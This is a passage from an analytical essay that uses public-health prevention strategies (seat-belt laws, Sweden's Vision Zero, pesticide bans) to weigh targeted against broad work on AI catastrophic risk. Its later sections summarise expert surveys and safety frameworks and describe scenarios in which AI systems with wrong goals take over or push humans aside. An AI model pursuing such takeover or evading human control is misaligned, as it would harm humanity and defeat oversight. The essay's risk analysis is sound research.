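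Seat-belt laws helped to close the gap. In the United States, a *primary* law lets police stop a driver for not wearing a belt. Under a *secondary* law, police can fine the driver only after stopping them for something else. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, compared states that passed these laws at different times between 1983 and 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5–9%. Death rates in the states that passed them had followed the same trend as elsewhere, then dropped around the time the law took effect, which makes another cause less likely. Secondary laws had a weaker effect, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

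A law only helps people who start wearing a belt because of it, so the 5–9% is smaller than the 45% for each wearer. If an extra 15% of people start wearing one, deaths should fall by about 7%.

### How many lives did safer cars save?

The best-known estimate is from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American agency that sets vehicle safety standards. Its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the number of deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019 at more than 860,000, including about 40,000 in 2019. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), so without these features, annual deaths might be about twice as high.

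Researchers can't count prevented deaths directly, so they estimate them from the deaths that occurred. Suppose 1,000 people die while wearing seat belts, and belts cut the risk of death by 45%. Those 1,000 are 55% of the people who would have died without belts. That total is about 1,820, so belts saved about 820 people.

In an earlier estimate, NHTSA credited vehicle safety technology with saving 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012 (The Regulatory Review, *Safety Standards Make an Impact*, 2015). Seat belts accounted for 54% of these. Features that protect people once a crash has begun, such as seat belts, air bags, stronger door locks and steering columns that absorb the impact, accounted for about 92% of the total. These features belong in the middle row of Haddon's matrix, which people miss if they only ask how to prevent crashes.

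In its announcement, NHTSA credits its standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths, but manufacturers fitted some of the equipment voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the monetary value of the benefits to the standards. If the deaths divide in the same way, the standards prevented about 540,000. All the equipment, whether required or voluntary, cost about $1 trillion over 52 years and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion. Most of that sum is the value placed on life and health, but savings on things like medical bills, lost work and damaged property alone came to $3.7 trillion.

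The second correction could be much bigger. The estimate assumes that safer cars don't change how people drive.

### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, challenged that assumption in 1975. Engineering studies at the time implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the compulsory safety devices. Peltzman found no such benefit. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal crashes increased. He argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which cancelled out almost all the gain. Economists now call this kind of response the *Peltzman effect*, or risk compensation.

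If he was right about the size of the effect, it would seriously weaken the case for automatic protection. Safety engineers would also have moved some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians, who had gained nothing from the new equipment.

Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's numbers. One reanalysis treated cars and motorcycles separately, dropped some of his indirect measures and found that regulation had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) did find some riskier driving, but the benefits of the engineering far outweighed it.

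Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise after a state passes a law. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant sign of this, although it also found that belts save far fewer lives than NHTSA assumed. With 22 more years of data, Anderson and colleagues reached the same conclusion about pedestrians and cyclists in their main analysis. But when they weighted states by population, deaths outside vehicles rose after a state upgraded from a secondary to a primary law in three of four versions of the analysis. That fits Peltzman's theory, so drivers may still offset some of the benefit of belts by driving less carefully.

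The clearest support for Peltzman comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, the safety improvements left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers know exactly how safe their cars are and win prizes for going faster, whereas ordinary drivers have less to gain from extra risk and may not know what safety features their cars have. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reviews earlier work and reports mixed results for other safety equipment. One study found that men, but not women, cycled faster when they wore a helmet, while another found that helmets had no effect on speed.

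In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the basic idea that people compensate for regulation, because a regulation doesn't remove their reasons for doing what they did before. That seems right as a warning to check for compensation, but the evidence from ordinary roads doesn't support his original claim that compensation cancels out the benefit.

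### Vision Zero in Sweden

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted *Vision Zero*, the goal of eventually eliminating road deaths and serious injuries. The policy's premise is that people will always make mistakes, so engineers should build roads on which those mistakes don't kill. Many countries have since adopted a similar approach under the name *Safe System*. The European Road Safety Observatory (2022) contrasts this approach with traditional road safety, which focused more on improving the behaviour of individual drivers.

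The best example is a change to some of Sweden's wide rural roads. In the 1990s, 3,500 kilometres of these roads accounted for 25% of the deaths on a national network of 100,000 kilometres. More than 70% of the deaths on them were in head-on crashes or after a vehicle ran off the road. From 1998, engineers rebuilt many of them as "2+1" roads, which have a barrier between the two directions and a third lane that alternates between directions for overtaking. Deaths on the rebuilt roads fell by 77%, according to *Results*, a presentation by the Swedish traffic researcher Vadeby.

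The total number of crashes causing injury barely changed, and drivers often hit the barrier. They also drove about 2 kilometres an hour faster where the limit was 90, much as Peltzman would have expected, but the roads still became far less deadly.

This was a high-risk strategy applied to roads instead of people. By the break-even rule used earlier for drugs, a measure that cuts deaths by 77% where 25% of them occur prevents about 19% of all deaths on the network. It worked so well partly because, unlike drug treatment, it didn't depend on people keeping appointments or taking tablets. Engineers may have started with roads that had just had a few unusually bad years, which would exaggerate the improvement, but hardly enough to explain a fall of 77%.

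Sweden also took measures that covered more of the road network. Its revised rural speed limits prevented about 17 deaths a year, 14 of them on roads where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h. Serious injuries rose by 15 a year on motorways where the limit increased from 110 to 120 km/h. On roads with speed cameras, average speeds fell by 4.3% and deaths by 30%. The cameras applied to every driver but slowed the fastest, most dangerous drivers the most.

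The national figures are harder to interpret. Sweden's official statistics, Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), record 203 road deaths in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War, and a death rate per head 71% lower than in 2000. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* puts Sweden's rate at 20 deaths per million people, the lowest in the European Union.

But the improvement began long before Vision Zero. Sweden's road deaths peaked at 1,313 a year in 1965 and 1966, according to the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. They had fallen to about 600 by 2000, so roughly two-thirds of the total decline came before the policy could have had much effect. Since then, Sweden hasn't clearly improved faster than its neighbours. The European Commission's *National Road Safety Profile* (2023) shows that Sweden's death rate fell at the same pace as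 the EU average over the two decades to 2020. The Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) reports that deaths fell by 26% in Sweden and 25% in the EU between 2012 and 2021, though serious injuries in Sweden fell by 45%.

This resembles the dispute over North Karelia. Supporters can argue that other countries copied Sweden, and that it is harder to keep cutting a rate that is already low. Sceptics can argue that cars were getting safer everywhere. Sweden is also not on course for its own target of at most 133 deaths in 2030. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* shows that the 213 deaths in 2024 were above the path towards that target.

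*Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach* (Elvik and Nævestad, 2023) compared elements of Norway's policy with changes in deaths and serious injuries. It concludes that the approach very likely made Norway's roads safer than they would otherwise have been, but acknowledges that its models can't prove cause and effect. The evidence for particular measures, such as barriers, is much better than the evidence that adopting the vision itself made a difference.

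### New drivers and drunk drivers

Some measures aimed at high-risk drivers have worked too. A *graduated licence* lets new drivers gain experience before they face the most dangerous conditions. At first they may drive only with a supervisor, then alone with restrictions, such as a ban on driving late at night or with several young passengers.

In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that the stronger American programmes reduced fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers by 26%, but fatal crashes among 18-year-olds rose by 12%. Some teenagers may have waited until they were 18 to get a licence, when the restrictions no longer applied, and so started with less practice. Nationally, the programmes were associated with about 1,350 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and nearly 1,100 more among 18-year-olds,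 an increase that a study of 16-year-olds alone would have missed.

Minimum drinking ages also target the young. According to Safe Home Alabama, they saved 537 lives in 2015. That is less than 4% of the number saved by seat belts, but a drinking age affects far fewer people.

An *alcohol interlock* is a breath tester connected to a car's ignition that stops the car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Courts and licensing authorities usually order interlocks for people caught driving drunk, who are easy to identify. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas, Beirness and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. While offenders had the device, the police typically caught them driving drunk again 67% less often than other offenders, but the difference disappeared after the device was removed.

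Rose would have predicted this, because an interlock leaves the cause in place. It can still save lives while it is fitted. *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) estimated that requiring interlocks for all offenders reduced deaths in crashes involving alcohol by 15%. *Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty and colleagues, 2017) found a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal limit. Both figures are well below 67%, partly because many drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent conviction and many offenders never have the device fitted.

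### Falls among older people

In 2020 two large trials tested whether doctors could prevent serious falls by finding older people at high risk and treating them. Trials of individual treatments had been promising, such as exercise, which reduces the rate of falls by about a quarter.

The American trial, STRIDE, covered 5,451 people aged 70 or over who were at raised risk of fall injuries. In half of the 86 medical practices, nurses assessed each person's risks, such as poor balance, unsuitable medicines or hazards at home, and helped them make a plan. *A Randomized Trial of a Multifactorial Strategy to Prevent Serious Fall Injuries* (Bhasin, Gill, Reuben and colleagues, 2020) reports that each year 4.9 of every 100 people in the programme had a first serious injury from a fall, compared with 5.3 in the other practices. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the margin of error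 ran from a 20% reduction to a 6% increase.

The English trial, PreFIT, enrolled 9,803 people aged 70 or over, whatever their risk. All received written advice, and two-thirds also got a questionnaire about falls. Of those who returned it, 37% were at raised risk, and the researchers offered them either an exercise programme or a full assessment with treatment. *Screening and Intervention to Prevent Falls and Fractures in Older People* (Lamb, Bruce, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) reports that neither approach reduced fractures. The fracture rate was 20% higher with exercise and 30% higher with the full assessment than with advice alone, though chance could explain both differences. The results make it unlikely that screening and exercise together cut fractures by more than 9%.

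A treatment that works in its own trial can achieve little once people drop out at each stage of a programme, as with screening for heart disease. The comparison groups also received some advice and ordinary medical care, so the trials measured only what the programmes added to that care.

### Suicide

It is very hard to predict who will die by suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro, Fox and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Known risk factors, such as depression or an earlier attempt, individually predicted later suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved in that time. Good care for people in distress is still worthwhile, but a national strategy that relies on identifying in advance who will die by suicide will miss many of those people.

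Even a much better test would mostly identify people who would not die by suicide, because suicide is rare. Suppose ten people in a population of 100,000 will die by suicide in a year, and a test picks out a tenth of the population that includes half of those ten. Of the 10,000 people identified, five would die by suicide.

Sri Lanka reduced suicides without having to predict them. In the mid-1990s it had one of the world's highest suicide rates, about 47 per 100,000 people a year, and many of the deaths involved pesticides. The government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages. *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell et al., 2007) found that the rate had halved by 2005, with almost 20,000 fewer suicides in the ten years after 1995 than in the ten years before. The rate kept falling after further bans. *Preventing deaths from pesticide self-poisoning* (Knipe,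 Gunnell and Eddleston, 2017) estimated that the restrictions had saved about 93,000 lives by 2015.

Sri Lanka didn't choose at random where the bans applied, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in suicides. Gunnell and colleagues checked several, including unemployment, divorce, alcohol sales and the civil war, and none followed the same pattern. The bans could prevent deaths without removing the reasons for people's distress, because many suicidal crises pass and most people who survive one don't go on to die by suicide.

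### Narrow in hazard, broad in reach

A pesticide ban is hard to place in the debate between Rose and his critics because the number of people a measure reaches is separate from the number of hazards it covers. The ban applies to the whole country, so it is a population strategy, but it deals with a single hazard and would do nothing about falls or car crashes.

| | Reaches selected people | Reaches everyone exposed |
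|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one hazard | Alcohol interlocks for offenders; screening for fall risk | Pesticide bans; barriers against head-on crashes |
| Aimed at many hazards | Moving accident-prone workers to safer jobs | Lower speed limits; faster ambulances |

Many of the clearest successes are narrow in hazard and broad in reach (the top right-hand cell). Rose's arithmetic explains why reach matters, because most injuries happen to people whom nobody could have picked out beforehand, but it has no bearing on whether a measure should cover one hazard or many. Citing seat belts or pesticide bans as support for broad AI safety work therefore confuses breadth of reach with breadth of hazard. A biology filter built into every AI model would also be narrow in hazard and broad in reach.

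Targeting only selected people sometimes worked. Interlocks and graduated licences work because a conviction or a new licence identifies the high-risk group with almost no extra work, and the device or the law then restricts what those people can do. Screening for fall risk required a questionnaire to find patients and then relied on their continued effort. Seat belts had a similar problem, since nearly every car had them long before nearly every passenger wore them.

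When a measure targets a single hazard, people may replace that hazard with another. Graduated licences seem to have moved some crashes from 16-year-olds to 18-year-olds. In Sri Lanka, deaths by other methods offset only a small part of those the bans prevented, so the total fell steeply. It's therefore important to count all deaths, not just those from the targeted hazard.

A narrow measure also has to target the right hazard. Sweden knew where to put its barriers, and Sri Lanka knew which products to ban, because both had years of records showing how people were dying.

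## Does the reasoning carry over from disease to AI?

There are no death records for AI catastrophes, because none has happened yet. The numbers from medicine and road safety therefore don't carry over to AI, but some of the reasoning might.

### Who is the patient?

Rose's argument is about people, so applying it to AI requires choosing what takes the place of a person. What counts as a population strategy depends on that choice.

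| The "patient" | High-risk strategy | Population strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A threat scenario | Work on the few most dangerous scenarios | Reduce a condition that makes many scenarios more likely |
| A developer | Closely supervise the most capable or most careless companies | Apply the same rules to every company |
| A deployment (one use of an AI system, such as a hospital's triage tool) | Add controls to the most dangerous uses | Build safer behaviour into every model |

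The first row is the choice between targeted and broad work. The same measure can fall in different columns in different rows. For example, the Massachusetts provision on independent testing is broad work because it covers many scenarios, but it is a high-risk strategy towards developers because it applies only to those with the most capable models.

Deployments are the closest match to patients. There are millions of them and some go wrong every day, so researchers can measure how often they fail. But reducing everyday failures doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses may be just as useful to a terrorist. Rose didn't have this problem, because he counted heart attacks and heart attacks were what he wanted to prevent.

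The comparison between disease and AI is weakest where threat scenarios stand in for patients. Everyone agrees on what counts as one person, but "cyberattack" could be one scenario or fifty. The break-even rule depends on how much of the total risk is in the treated group, so defining a few scenarios very broadly can make AI risk look concentrated. A sensible limit is to define a scenario no more broadly than a single piece of work can address. A filter on biology questions would then count as reducing the risk of engineered viruses, but not the risk of misuse in general.

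### How much does a shared factor matter?

Total risk can be written as a sum over scenarios:

*R* = *w*₁*p*₁(*f*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*f*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*f*) + *u*(*f*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first scenario, *w*₁ is a weight for how bad it would be, and *u* is the risk from scenarios that nobody has named. The letter *f* stands for the level of a shared risk factor, such as racing. (Adding probabilities slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because two could happen, but the error is small when the probabilities are small.)

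Targeted work lowers one of the *p*s directly. Broad work lowers *f*, which in turn lowers every *p* that depends on it. Broad work may also lower *u*, which targeted work can lower only by luck.

Toby Ord suggests measuring a risk factor's importance by imagining the world without it. He borrowed the idea from global health research, where people ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he imagines ruling out war between great powers for a century. He guesses that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He put that risk at one in six for the century, so great-power war would account for about 1.7 percentage points, far more than asteroids do, although war might never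 kill everyone by itself.

Nobody could abolish racing at the press of a button, so a more practical version of the measure uses the lowest level that anyone could achieve:

importance of a factor = *R*(present level) − *R*(lowest achievable level)

The same subtraction works for a threat scenario, so scenarios and factors can be compared. But, as with causes of death, the results can't be added together. In an invented example, total risk is 4%, racing doubles the probability of every scenario, and weak oversight doubles it again. Ending racing alone would remove 2 percentage points, and so would fixing oversight alone. Doing both would remove only 3, because the second change would halve the 2 points left after the first.

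A risk factor matters mostly through the biggest risks it affects. Making a 10% risk a tenth more likely adds one percentage point, while making a one in 10,000 risk ten times as likely adds only 0.09. So if racing does most of its harm by making loss of control more likely, people working against racing and people working on loss of control are largely trying to remove the same risk.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he considered his own idea dangerous because people might use it to justify generic work on popular causes and neglect specific risks that hardly anyone was working on. Better education, for example, might reduce existential risk, but so might many other things that people already value. A factor can also be so large, and affected by so many things, that one more person working on it makes almost no difference. Ord's measure gives the size of a problem, but not what an extra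 pound or researcher would achieve.

### Where the analogy breaks

A doctor can learn from 10,000 patients, but there is only one world to observe. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was good. Ord infers from humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 2,000 per century. We can't estimate the risk from AI this way because AI has no such long record.

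This is a bigger problem for broad work. Biologists can test one step of a threat model, as in the Active Site trial, but campaigners who slow the race can't observe what would have happened if it had continued. Comparing the leading developers won't reveal what racing does if all of them are racing, just as researchers in Rose's imaginary country of smokers couldn't learn what smoking does by comparing its residents. Racing could still be the most important cause, but the case for that has to rest on how racing works and on what has happened in other industries.

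The objection that population strategies neglect the people in most danger is also weaker when there is only one world. A catastrophe that could kill millions threatens nearly everyone, so few people have a special claim to be helped first.

Unlike diseases, attackers can plan around a defense. A terrorist who can't get past a filter may try another pathogen, another model or another weapon. Suppose one scenario accounts for 40% of total risk. Targeted work that halves it would remove 20% of the total, but only 10% if half of the attackers it stops switch to something equally dangerous. In Sri Lanka, few people switched to other suicide methods after the pesticide bans, but someone in a suicidal crisis is less likely than a terrorist to spend months looking for a way around the rules.

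Blocking many routes at once is more valuable when attackers can adapt. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* describes ways to do this for pandemics, including better ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet light, and sequencing all the genetic material in samples of waste water or airport air. These measures work against a wide range of pathogens, including new ones, and require little change in public behaviour. They are still targeted work, because they help only against disease. So the best response to an adaptable attacker may be targeted work that covers a wider range of threats. Broad work has to deal with adaptation too, since a company facing a compulsory test can train its model to pass it.

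Both kinds of work are easier because only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Population measures appealed to Rose partly because doctors would struggle to find and treat everyone at risk. A regulator can visit every leading AI company, and those companies can apply a biology filter to nearly everyone who uses their models. But Rose's arithmetic about large numbers of people at small risk doesn't apply to a handful of companies. One company that ignores a rule could cause a catastrophe, however well the others behave on average.

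Some catastrophes would also be irreversible, which makes it harder to choose targets. In medicine, the high-risk strategy was most justified for people who had already had a heart attack, but humanity can't learn from its own extinction which scenario deserved more attention. Near misses could provide some of that information, but only if somebody reports them.

Speed also matters more when harm is irreversible, which can favour targeted work. North Karelia took forty years to lower its average cholesterol by a fifth. If a dangerous model is two years away, a developer may be able to build a filter in time, while a slow change in the industry's habits would come too late.

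### Counting incidents without knowing exposure

Health researchers can measure blood pressure and count cigarettes, but there is no agreed unit for measuring racing. Even for ordinary harms from AI, researchers rarely know how much the systems are used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied methods from disease surveillance to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents reported in the media, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. A rise in that number could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention.

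Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where the database can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used the database and the official collision reports separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", much as health agencies do in an epidemic. The two sources gave the same phase in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20.

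Accounting for mileage can also change the apparent trend. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from the end of 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles fell. The fall could easily be due to chance, but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage data.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the statistics. From reading the reports in the database, they identified three turning points: the first incident in California involving Waymo, the arrival of its rival Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal. They say two of these mark the period of greatest risk. However, they had already analysed the official collision data, so this was not a fair test of what experts could do without it.

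Abraham and colleagues' other example is deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), for which there are no official records. To estimate how many people were using deepfake tools, they counted how often programmers had bookmarked eight of them on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Their adjusted measure of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. But bookmarks are a poor measure of how often people use a tool. The six-phase rules also classed those months as "mitigated", meaning that controls were containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any control was working, so the label depends on what is already known about the controls and can't be evidence of whether they work.

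*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also separates harm per use from the amount of use and the amount of reporting, and tests this approach on chatbots and self-harm. Its conclusion is more optimistic: imperfect public data can already support a meaningful analysis. That may be true of harms that happen often, but a catastrophe that has never happened provides no incidents to classify.

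The two examples also differ in what anyone can do about the harm. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations. No company could do the same for deepfakes, because people had copied the tools thousands of times before any authority took an interest. The measured risk from deepfakes fell after TikTok introduced a new policy in August 2020, but not after broad measures such as the EU's AI Act. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules work when they apply to a chokepoint, such as a platform that many users depend on. The evidence for this is thin, because the database held very few deepfake incidents in 2020.

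The distinction is still useful for AI models. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it, as Uber withdrew its cars. Once the weights have been published or stolen, nobody can recall every copy. A law that strengthens oversight of developers may therefore help a lot with models that developers still control, but very little with models whose weights are already out.

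### What 272 experts expected

There are no AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have to ask people how the risk is divided between scenarios. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

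The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a global collapse of democracy.

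The experts gave two sets of answers. "Business as usual" assumed that companies and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are four of the five risks with the highest expected severity:

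| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (margin of error) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The survey calls racing "competitive dynamics". "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. The fifth risk was false information, at 12.8%. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with pragmatic mitigations.

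Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation (22.1%). If people had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so the top choice got only about twice that.

These answers make AI risk look spread out, which would favour broad work. The five risks with the highest expected severity account for at most 36% of the summed catastrophe probabilities. By comparison, in the medical model with the gentlest rise in risk, the top fifth of people would have had about 46% of the cases.

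Part of the reason may be the low threshold for a catastrophe. One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total. That loss would be serious, but very different from several million deaths. Inequality and environmental harm could plausibly cost $100 billion by 2030, but they are much less likely to kill millions by then. A higher threshold might therefore leave most of the risk in fewer scenarios.

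Ord's estimates, which count only existential catastrophes, are much more concentrated. He put the risk from AI at one in ten this century and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. Together they make up 80% of his total of one in six. By his numbers, halving the risk from AI would do three times as much good as abolishing great-power war. But his "risk from AI" covers many routes to disaster, so we can't infer from it whether the risk within AI is concentrated too.

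### Why the percentages are hard to use

Doctors usually estimate that a group of men has a 22% risk of a heart attack by counting heart attacks in similar men. The Delphi percentages, by contrast, are averages of what people believe, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Only 163 of the 826 people invited directly or through other participants completed the survey, and people who agree to take part in a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

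Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Most of that gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe, though, because the tournaments used a threshold of around 800 million deaths instead of one million.

A second problem is that the list of 24 risks includes both causes and their effects. If a terrorist makes a virus with a model that its developer released hastily to beat a rival, an expert could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. Some experts did count harms under their causes. One raised their scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that other severe harms "can be traced back" to it. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance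 of catastrophe because it was "a direct cause of other harms".

Adding the percentages would therefore count some catastrophes several times. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall risk from the separate figures, because the experts never estimated the overall risk and the outcomes are probably correlated.

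The effect of mitigation is also hard to interpret. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while the chance from dangerous capabilities fell by 44%, from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues note that higher risks had more room to fall. But competitive dynamics started lower and fell by about as many percentage points, so the experts may have thought that racing was easier to reduce.

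The question itself may also have produced this result. Many people fear racing because it stops companies and governments from taking precautions, but the experts had to assume that both were taking sensible ones, which excludes much of the problem. They also disagreed about how hard racing is to control. One thought developers could easily limit it, for example by forming a joint insurance company and policing each other through it. Another expected competition to make firms release models even when they knew serious harm was likely.

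The figures don't show which kind of work is the better use of money either. Each expert could imagine different mitigations, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what these would cost or how well they would work. They also didn't ask Ord's question of how far total risk would fall if racing dropped to its lowest achievable level.

### Can anyone foresee the right scenario?

Averaging experts' estimates can make the risk look spread across threats even if every expert thinks it is concentrated. Suppose one expert puts 90% of the risk on engineered viruses and 10% on loss of control, and another does the reverse. Their average is 50% for each threat.

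An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021), found this kind of disagreement. It went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible. In the first, a single hostile system takes over the world. In the second, many systems seek influence and eventually push humans aside. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want, and humans gradually lose influence over the future. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

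The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. But every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and nearly two-thirds of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three of them. The researchers also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

How concentrated the results look also depends on how the scenarios are grouped. The first three all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and the median researcher gave them a combined 50% of the risk. If alignment research could reduce all three, it would target half of the risk, while research on only the single hostile system would target much less.

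A funder who can't tell which experts are right has good reason to spread funding across scenarios, which strengthens the case for broad work. But the same uncertainty makes it valuable to find out who is right. In the Canadian heart study, a better way of choosing whom to treat more than doubled the number of deaths prevented. Better threat models could similarly improve AI safety work by showing which scenarios deserve the most attention. Clarke and colleagues also wanted more research on the scenarios, though they acknowledged that earlier attempts had not resolved the disagreement.

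The most popular answer in the survey was "other scenarios", with a median of 20%. Most of the scenarios people described had no public write-up. This is the *u* in the formula, and the researchers thought it was large. Opinions also changed quickly. Since starting work in the field, 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system scenario, which had received far more study than the others.

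Ord has had to revise a scenario too. *The Precipice* focused on AI systems that pursue goals the way game-playing programs pursue victory. A few years later, the leading systems were language models, which weren't agents by nature. Ord wrote that the classic scenario no longer directly applied to them, but he also expected people to turn them into powerful agents. People have since done so, and the old scenario is relevant again in a different form.

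Experts can miss a scenario for decades. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people had worried since 1945 that nuclear weapons could end the world, but that nobody described nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, until the early 1980s. Anyone who had prepared only for blast and radiation would have been unprepared for it. A treaty that reduced the number of warheads, or made war less likely, would have reduced the risk even before anyone knew about nuclear winter.

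One reader of the 2020 survey used its results to estimate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results supported this, because the researchers surveyed were so uncertain and the scenarios overlapped. He also thought it was wrong to match each kind of work with one scenario, since some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He expected to learn much more from comparing specific plans.

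## What does work on named AI threats achieve, and what does it miss?

The most detailed plans for targeted work are the AI developers' own safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks' central idea is the *capability threshold*, a level of skill at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards. The companies watch for different skills but follow roughly the same steps, which are easiest to see for biological weapons.

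### From a threat model to a release decision

A company begins by writing a threat model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a scenario in which a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background, uses a model to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes much the same person and gives a science degree as an example of that background.

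The company then looks for the step where AI would help most. In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack. Half of them make a workable plan, a fifth of those get the materials, one in 50 of those makes the pathogen, and half of those manage to release it. The result is one successful attack every ten years. If a model helped everyone make a workable plan, successful attacks would double. If it instead raised the share who can make the pathogen from one in 50 to one in ten, there would be five times as many. The laboratory work is therefore the step to worry about, which is why the Active Site trial tested it. Since an attacker has to complete every step, a safeguard can prevent the attack by blocking just one.

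The next step is to set the threshold. OpenAI has two for biology. A model is *High* if it gives novices meaningful help with making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is *Critical* if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without a person. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one that no single test detected.

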